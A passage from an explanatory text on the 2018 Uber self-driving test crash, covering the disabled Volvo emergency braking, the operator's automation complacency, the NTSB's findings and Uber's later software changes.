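The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could have acted as a second check, but engineers had set it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave NTSB investigators two reasons. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also could not assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands, so the car had no arbiter between the two controllers.

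Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to walk out of its path, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The result comes from the manufacturer and assumes ideal sensors. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, the upper end of the range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. But even a less reliable second system might have helped, because its errors would have been partly independent of those of Uber's software.

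Instead, the design relied on the operator as the backup controller. In the last three minutes before impact, she had looked down 23 times at the centre console, where she kept her phone, and she looked up only about a second before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Complacency has a similar result to the dependence of trained agents, but it develops without a reward signal. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

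Uber changed its software so that it keeps an object's previous positions when the classification changes and applies the maximum permitted braking even when braking can only soften an impact. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber also made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving, although both companies had previously considered the combination incompatible. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing such vehicles on public roads.
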